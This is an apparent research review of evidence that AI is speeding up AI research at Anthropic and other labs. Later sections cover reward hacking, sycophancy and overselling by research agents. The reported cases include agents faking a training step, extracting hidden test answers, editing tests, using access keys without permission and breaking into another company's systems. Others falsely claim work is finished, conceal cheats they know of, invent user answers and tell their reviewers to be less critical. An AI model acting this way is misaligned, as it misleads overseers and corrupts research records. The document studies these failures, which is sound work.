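Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, but left out details that were in the private version. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that the true acceleration might plausibly exceed 2.

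The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning that Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed this threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not.

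On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. The company did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. McCandlish had promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", but the company said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and would report further.

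### Code written and research led

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. For example, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

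Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the code figure is still informative. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic. Research output could grow less than the amount of code does. For example, if coding and other work contribute equally to output, and output grows with the square root of each, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, which depends heavily on the quality of the code. An agent that writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100 triples the amount of code without doing any more research.

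Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. This share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so lenient ratings could inflate the share. Even an accurate share would not measure the speed-up. Claude might replace people on a quarter of the work without doing it any faster, or it might run thousands of extra experiments that nobody would have bothered to run otherwise.

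OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. The success rate on such tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much human time the agent saves, because someone has to notice when it has gone wrong and work out how to fix it. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make progress in deep learning.

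METR has assessed only Anthropic in this way, so a doubled pace there does not show that the rest of the industry has sped up as much.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), two of METR's reasons were that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

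AI can speed up programming much more than it speeds up research. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and ten days to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the result arrives less than two days sooner. The researcher can use the saved time to prepare more experiments, but these need chips too, and she has probably already tried her most promising idea.

People can also be wrong about their own speed. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. Perhaps working with AI took less effort, and they mistook that for taking less time.

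The 19 per cent figure is now out of date. It comes from tools that were available before agents could work alone for hours, and from a small group of people who knew their projects well. The gap between measured and perceived speed is still useful to know about, because people thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had actually slowed them down.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged its results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the measured benefit will be too small. For example, if AI halved the working time of five developers and made no difference to another five, the average saving would be 25 per cent. If four of the first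 five dropped out, the average among the rest would be only about 8 per cent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several agents working at once. These problems will affect anyone who repeats the experiment, because as AI becomes a normal part of the job, fewer people will agree to work without it and it will be harder to choose a baseline.

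Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on people's perceptions. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. On one question, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR found some reasons to doubt that the gains were this large, including that its own staff gave lower estimates.

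METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey of its staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. Self-reports from surveys inside and outside Anthropic do support the view that AI is helping more than it did a year ago, but they are a poor guide to how much more.

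### Doubts about the benchmark trend

Several critics accept the test scores but interpret them differently. Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. A larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that once Ord adjusts for this jump, the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Before METR's report appeared, Todd had raised similar doubts about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He suggested that its strong results could be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind other developers and had caught up. He also considered a third possible explanation, an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that the model was about five times as large. A company can make such a jump once by using chips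 earlier than planned, but it cannot keep increasing compute at that rate.

Anthropic's next release gave this view some support. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, was 5.8 AECI points above the earlier trend. That trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above the trend, but it was a weaker model than Mythos, so its score did not show how capable Anthropic's best models were.

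The unreleased models are the main evidence against a one-off jump. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a step up at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. The later internal models continue the faster trend, which is hard to explain with one large training run. But there are only three of them, and outsiders cannot test them.

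Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord differently. He says METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of its analysis that Anthropic did not redact. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This fairly answers the charge that METR concluded too much from one line on a graph, but outsiders cannot assess how strong the redacted evidence is.

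Some people who doubted the acceleration have changed their minds. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to weaken it, and says he ended up convinced. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but now says he was seriously wrong.

It is also unclear how well benchmark results carry over to real research work. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. He was writing before METR's assessment and about a different company, so both findings can be right. METR says it does not know how far the doubling extends to broader, less clearly specified work. Time horizons cannot resolve this, because cheating by the models distorts the latest measurements.

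The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely and a speedup by a factor of 2 plausible. The case that AI is the main cause is weaker because it relies more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Twice the pace, with or without a self-sustaining loop

A doubling is compatible with the September 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each ECI point raised research effort by about 9 per cent, less than the 15 per cent needed for a self-sustaining loop. That threshold assumes that outside inputs stay fixed, whereas METR measured the pace at a company that was still adding staff and chips.

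Even a loop too weak to sustain itself multiplies the progress that comes from new staff and chips. At 9 per cent per point, it would eventually more than double that progress, so a company that gained 10 points a year from staff and chips alone could end up gaining more than 20. By METR's estimates, the additional help from AI has raised Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 1.9. A loop that can't sustain itself could produce that increase, which is a factor of about 1.6.

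METR's result does not confirm the calibration, because a loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubled pace. If staff and chips kept growing at a steady rate, the pace would eventually level off at a new, higher level with a loop below the threshold, but would keep rising with one above it. A single year of faster progress is too short to tell which is happening. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and says its estimate will be too low if it has given this evidence too little weight.

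Two delays at Anthropic will make it harder to tell over the next year how much AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. If progress slows, the cause could be these delays rather than a smaller speedup from AI. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delays.

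## Reward hacking: research agents that raise the score without doing the work

METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. On such tasks, an agent can sometimes raise its grade without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. If nobody notices, the company records progress it has not made and bases its next experiments on that record.

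### How training teaches shortcuts

A grader checks for evidence of success, which an attempt can often produce without succeeding. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case involving GenProg, a program that improved code through random changes and selection. Told to sort a list, GenProg returned an empty one. This passed because the checker tested only whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as sorted.

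Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it makes high-scoring attempts more likely however they earned the score. Suppose a model tries a coding exercise 100 times, solves it in five attempts and passes the tests by cheating in another five. All ten get full marks, so training reinforces solving and cheating equally. If the exercise is too hard for the model to solve, training reinforces only the cheating. Developers can't avoid this by setting easy exercises, because a model learns little from a task it already solves every time.

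An experiment by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research suggests that training leads models to favour what the grader prefers over what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review by Rogero (2026) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the experiment. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grader preferred, then tested it where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and increasingly so as training went on.

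The habit then carries over to tasks the trained model has never seen. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that reinforcement learning teaches broad traits, such as persistence, a willingness to try long shots and attention to how the work will be evaluated. This hypothesis would explain why reward hacking is hard to train away, since a good researcher needs the same traits.

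Some shortcuts involve nothing like intent. Rogero describes a model trained to spot pneumonia in chest scans, which learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Recent language models, however, often explain their cheating. Rogero reports that in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of the cheating episodes.

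### A faster program that trains nothing

METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples of one kind of task. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that o1-preview failed several times to speed up the script, then replaced the training step with code that copied an existing model and slightly altered its numbers at random, so that the output looked freshly trained.

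METR was only testing the model, so the script was not used after the test. Suppose a company had used it. The original script takes eight hours, five of them for training, and the agent's version takes three. A correctness check finds the output almost identical to a reference model, because the output is a copy of that model. The team's log shows a time saving of more than 60 per cent, and everyone switches to the new script.

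A month later, a colleague uses the script to compare two sets of training text. Both runs produce equally good models because neither involved any training. She concludes that the choice of text makes no difference and drops a set that would have improved the next model. Her experiment was well designed, and nothing in the results indicates a problem with the script. When she asks an agent to continue the project, it reads her conclusion in the notes and proposes no further changes to the text.

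Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built an agent to speed up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Sakana's check ran the original program first and then the agent's version. One of the agent's programs did no calculation and returned the answer that the original had left in memory. Sakana released its results without noticing, and independent researchers later found the flaw. If the company had kept the program for its own use, fewer people could have found it.

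The second half resembles what Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports from work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Agents commonly cheated on very difficult, long-running projects. Agents that later worked on the same project often did not mention it, partly because they believed misleading write-ups. Runs with cheating also accomplished less but looked better to a reviewer. These are one user's impressions from unusually hard tasks, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

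### Why more attempts select more cheats

When agents are cheap to run, a team can try the same task many times and keep the best result, which makes rare cheating much more important. Suppose agents cheat in 1 per cent of attempts and cheating always gets the highest score. The best of *n* attempts then comes from cheating whenever at least one attempt involves it, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

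| Attempts per task | Chance that the best is a cheat, if 1 in 100 cheats | If 1 in 1,000 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 700 | 99.9% | 50% |

The last column also shows the effect of better detection. A check that removes nine in ten cheats cuts the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but running ten times as many attempts cancels that benefit.

Cheating doesn't always raise an agent's score, but when it does, it can beat honest work by a wide margin. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), where agents build other agents, an automated auditor flagged five trials for attempted hacks. The organisers had sealed off the scoring system, so none of the five raised its test score. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one chip to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The best agent averaged 23.2 per cent on the benchmarks,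 while the official versions of the same models, tuned by their developers, averaged 51.1 per cent. Some agents downloaded a ready-tuned model instead of training their own. An agent that submitted the official version would score more than twice as high as the best agent.

The calculation also assumes that cheats are spread evenly over tasks. If an agent cheated in every attempt at 1 per cent of tasks and never on the others, the average rate would be the same, but the best of 100 attempts would be a cheat on only 1 per cent of tasks. Real cheating falls somewhere between these two cases. That is only partly reassuring, because agents seem to cheat most on tasks where honest attempts fail, and a team is likely to run the most attempts on those tasks.

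Many automated research systems build each attempt on the best one so far. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits the training program of a small model, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change only if one score improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes overnight. The gains held on a model twice as deep, which suggests they were mostly real. A single successful cheat could have spoiled the run by setting a score that no real improvement could beat, so the program would have discarded every later one.

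### How often agents cheat

Measured rates of reward hacking range from zero to 95 per cent, and much of the difference comes from the task and its instructions. In early tests of o3 in 2025, METR found reward hacking attempts in 1 to 2 per cent of runs on its autonomy and AI research tasks. Later work tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, in several settings.

| Task given to GPT-5 | Cheating rate | Reported by |
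|---|---|---|
| Contest problems with sound tests | 0.7% | Gabor and colleagues |
| METR's autonomy and AI research tasks | 2.3% | METR, cited by Gabor and colleagues |
| Contest problems with flawed or arbitrary tests | 44% | Gabor and colleagues |
| Contest problems with one test made wrong on purpose | 2.9% | *ImpossibleBench* |
| Bugs in real software, one test made wrong on purpose | 76% | *ImpossibleBench* |

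In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and a folder of tests that the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems had tests that rejected some correct answers, so the 44 per cent is only four cases. On about a fifth of the problems with sound tests, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that used some structured approach but did not solve the problem in general. In three cases such code passed even the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues did not count this as reward hacking, but in research it would have much the same effect.

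*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. No honest solution can pass these tests, so every pass is a cheat. GPT-5's 76 per cent pass rate therefore doesn't predict how it behaves on ordinary work. But many research tasks are also impossible to complete honestly. For example, an agent told to speed up a program that is already as fast as possible has no honest way to report success.

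Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In METR's 2025 tests, according to Rogero, a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts with the original instructions, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of contest problems from 92 per cent to 1 per cent by telling it to stop and report flawed tests. Unlike METR's instructions, theirs gave the model an acceptable alternative when it was stuck. On real software, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

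Newer models have reward hacked at high rates even when the tests were not deliberately broken. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its runs on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. In some runs it tried elaborate ways of extracting the grading criteria from the testing software. Rogero also cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, and classified 63 per cent of the successful fixes as known solutions that Opus had retrieved instead of working out. Looking up an existing fix is sensible in everyday programming, but it makes the score a misleading predictor of how well a model does research, because a new research question has no published answer to look up.

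These rates include only the cheats that were caught, so if half the cheats on complicated tasks were missed, the measured rate for those tasks would be half the true rate. Zhong and colleagues used Claude models as monitors, which caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheats on contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on real software. In one case, the monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that a wrong change was necessary to keep older code working.

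Most of this evidence concerns ordinary programming. In *PostTrainBench*, where the task is AI research, agents sometimes trained on the test questions, or found access keys and used them without permission. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives the agent a scorer it can read, and in some tasks edit, then recalculates the score on data the agent never sees. If the agent's score rises by ten points and the recalculated score by two, eight points of the claimed improvement are not real.

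### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating has made one leading model almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests, and in another it extracted hidden material that described the expected answer.

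METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Scored that way, Sol's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that at nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and notes that the 11.3-hour estimate is roughly level with that of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

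The gap comes from different assumptions about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks, which underestimates it if it could have. Counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Discarding them produced an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

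The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days. With a model that cheats this much, a developer that used time horizons to judge whether its last year of research had produced progress could reach almost any conclusion it wanted. Tadepalli's estimate of the return on capability relies on the same series of measurements, though he took its growth rate from many models, not just Sol.

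METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

### Nine agents and an open research question

Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision shows both what research agents can do with a clear score and how they try to raise that score without doing the work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a different vague starting direction. The copies shared findings and code. They closed 97 per cent of the gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent.

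The agents' main task was to train a small language model to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, using only labels from a model about one-eighth its size. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspaces. The agents could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned a score each time.

The agents found several ways to raise the score without answering the research question. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Both methods gave accurate labels but were useless for the experiment, which was meant to represent cases where nobody can check the answer so easily. Agents also retrained with many random starting points and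 kept the run that happened to score best, and used the server's feedback to work out the correct answers for a few test examples.

Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game, but none of them predicted these hacks. When they patched one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

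Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified the hacked entries. This supports the 97 per cent figure but doesn't rule out milder forms of the problem. With unlimited submissions, even an honest agent tends to keep whatever happens to suit the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the development process.

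Testing the agents' methods on different data was therefore a better check. The best method closed 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, which was still about double the human result. The second-best closed 75 per cent on mathematics but made coding performance worse. At least one of the agents' ideas had real value, but the original score did not show which ones would work on other data.

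The final trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had closed 78 per cent of the gap in the original task. The method that closed 97 per cent has apparently not been tested this way, so the failure is weaker evidence against the agents' work than the summary implies. The trial still warns that testing can be expensive, because the agents' search was cheap but checking one of the resulting methods at full scale required the company's own staff and training systems.

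### Whether better models cheat more

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cursor found the same overall pattern, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Rogero also cites SpecBench, a test built on long coding projects, in which more capable models cheated less. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in cheating over time across all developers, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

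Part of the disagreement probably comes from testing successive models on the same tasks. Suppose a model cheats on half of the tasks it cannot solve. If it solves 40 out of 100, it cheats on 30. A better model that solves 80 cheats on only 10, so it appears much more honest on the benchmark. But its developer will soon give it harder work, and if it solves only 40 of 100 harder tasks, it will cheat on 30 again. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out this explanation for the decline they saw. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

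Results for Claude fit this account. Gabor and colleagues found no cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their contest problems, but METR caught the later and more capable Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in most of its attempts at MirrorCode. The comparison is loose, since both the model and the tasks changed. One result points the other way, since models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. But the altered tasks were all impossible, so models could not pass honestly even when the original was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may also take longer to find in a complicated codebase.

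If reward hacking depends on how difficult a task is relative to a model's ability, better models will not end it in AI research, because companies will keep giving them problems at the limit of their ability. Developers may still reduce it by training models with better graders, which could partly explain the decline at Anthropic.

The evidence is more consistent in showing that cheats have become more elaborate. Early systems found flaws in simple scoring rules by chance. Models in 2026 have combined several steps to get at hidden answers, and in July OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Elaborate cheats can be harder to detect, so a fall in the measured rate of cheating could mean that models cheat less or that graders miss more of it. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and says it could become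 more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that ordinary pre-release testing cannot determine whether models are behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

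## Sycophancy and overselling: work shaped to please whoever judges it

An agent that reward hacks exploits a scoring rule, but much of research has none. Instead, a person or another model judges the work by reading a report on it. An agent can win over that reader by agreeing with them, which is sycophancy, or by making faulty or unfinished work sound successful, which is overselling. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for the general tendency of models to try to look as if they have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well.

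### How training on approval teaches agreement

No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so developers ask people to choose the better of two answers. The developers train a preference model on these choices to predict how much people would like a new answer, then use its predictions as scores in reinforcement learning.

Training on human preferences rewards the assistant for whatever raters like, and raters often see only the finished answer. Suppose two reports describe the same experiment, and only one mentions that some of the runs crashed. Raters without the logs can't tell which report is more accurate. If 55 per cent of them prefer the one that omits the crashes, the preference model learns to score such reports slightly higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards leaving crashes out of every report, even though raters were almost evenly split.

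Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

The same researchers tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It usually scored an answer that explained the user's mistake above one that convincingly agreed with the user, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Approval is therefore least reliable as a sign of truth when claims are hard to check, as many in AI research are. Training for approval isn't the only cause of sycophancy, because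 Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training scores. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well on automated tests before the launch, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users in a small trial liked it. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to launch.

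Human raters may contribute less to sycophancy than this history suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices. In a collection that Sharma and colleagues had also used, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, with the rest tied. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while raters in a collection from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

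Models that grade other models can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on these criteria and another on the opposite criteria. For all 20 values, the copy trained on Claude's original criteria inappropriately agreed with users more often. The average gap was only about 3 percentage points, though it was still growing when training ended. The researchers had picked values likely to cause problems, and when they chose values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

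### How often recent models agree when they should not

Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement as sycophantic only when a claim called for correction or doubt, since agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent for the best model to 47.88 per cent for the worst.

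Placing a one-paragraph description of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. An assistant that keeps notes on a researcher's opinions may have a similar problem.

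The user's manner mattered more than the description. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from users who seemed open to it. A researcher who is sure of her idea may therefore get less useful feedback on it.

These rates don't show how often models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the users were synthetic and their messages were designed to elicit sycophancy. Small changes to a test also affect its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46 per cent of their answers on average, though some of those changes may have corrected mistakes.

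### From a hunch to the next agent's notes

The tests did not involve research projects, but the same habits could damage one at several points. Take again the researcher who suspects that models learn faster from text ordered from easiest to hardest. She tells her assistant that she expects the idea to work. The assistant has read that similar methods produced little or no gain, but it calls her idea promising, and she gives the idea a week of compute that another could have used.

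The assistant trains four pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on ordered text and the other on shuffled text. In three pairs, ordering reduces the error rate by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points. In the fourth, training on ordered text becomes unstable, and the error rate is 1.2 points higher than with shuffled text. Across all four pairs, ordering raises the error rate by an average of 0.1 points. The assistant dismisses the fourth pair as a technical fault and reports an average improvement of about 0.27 points from the other three.

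The assistant also tests the models on ten benchmarks. Six show no difference, two show a loss and two show a gain. The numbers in its report are all correct, but the report leads with the gains. The assistant then writes in the project notes that ordered text works better. The next agent reads the notes but not the logs, and uses ordered text in all its experiments. When one of the experiments becomes unstable, the agent looks for the cause in its own changes.

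Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project and record the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. Its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and wrote a dozen product decisions into the file. The user noticed only because they could not remember being asked anything. They would not have had that clue if the decisions had been technical choices they expected an agent to make.

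### Greenblatt's experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Greenblatt's April 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 covers overselling as well as cheating. He often left the models to complete large projects on their own. Opus 4.5 regularly declared these projects finished when parts of them were undone. Its final message was often a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and it played down the gaps or left them out. When he asked it to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

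In another project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, so that they could be interrupted. Opus wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. Opus described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It admitted that it had not done the conversion, but only when Greenblatt asked directly.

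Agents have failed to mention flaws that would have ruined an experiment. Greenblatt had agents build a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions in the first version included one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. It identified the problem immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

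Another agent had to combine several attempts at raising a score, one of which blatantly cheated. The agent's summary included enough detail for a careful reader to detect the cheating, but the agent didn't point it out. Greenblatt found out only after he had told the agent to merge the attempts and tune the result, and it had done so. When he asked, the agent immediately said that it had known.

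The agents also made excuses for missing work, describing it as a task for the future or blaming time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt tried requiring Opus 4.5 to confirm that it had thoroughly completed a checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes confirmed this falsely. He says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but a false confirmation comes close. He almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

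These are one researcher's impressions, and his tasks were often very difficult or hard to check. He expects far fewer problems when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming.

### AI reviewers who believe the report

Greenblatt found that having a second agent check the first one's work helped. On fairly simple projects, a reviewer usually gave a reasonable picture if he told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work. On harder projects, the first agent's report often misled the reviewer. Reviewers accepted the excuse that a missing part was a known limitation. They often noticed cheating but still overstated what the project had achieved. Occasionally, a report convinced even a reviewer told to look for the kind of cheating the first agent had done.

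Greenblatt blames a mixture of gullible reviewers and misleading reports. In principle, a reviewer could ignore the report and examine the code and logs, but a large project has a lot of both, and the report affects which parts the reviewer examines and what it expects to find. When agents started their own reviewers, they sometimes gave them instructions that made the review much less critical.

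Repeated review can make this worse. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a flawed project 10 per cent of the time, and the author rewords the report after each rejection without fixing the flaw. If each review is independent, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 41 per cent. Greenblatt saw something similar in a system of agents that used regular reviews to decide what to work on next. Reviewers seemed to judge project quality somewhat less well, and he suspects that the work had in effect adapted to the reviews.

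### Ordinary sessions and newer models

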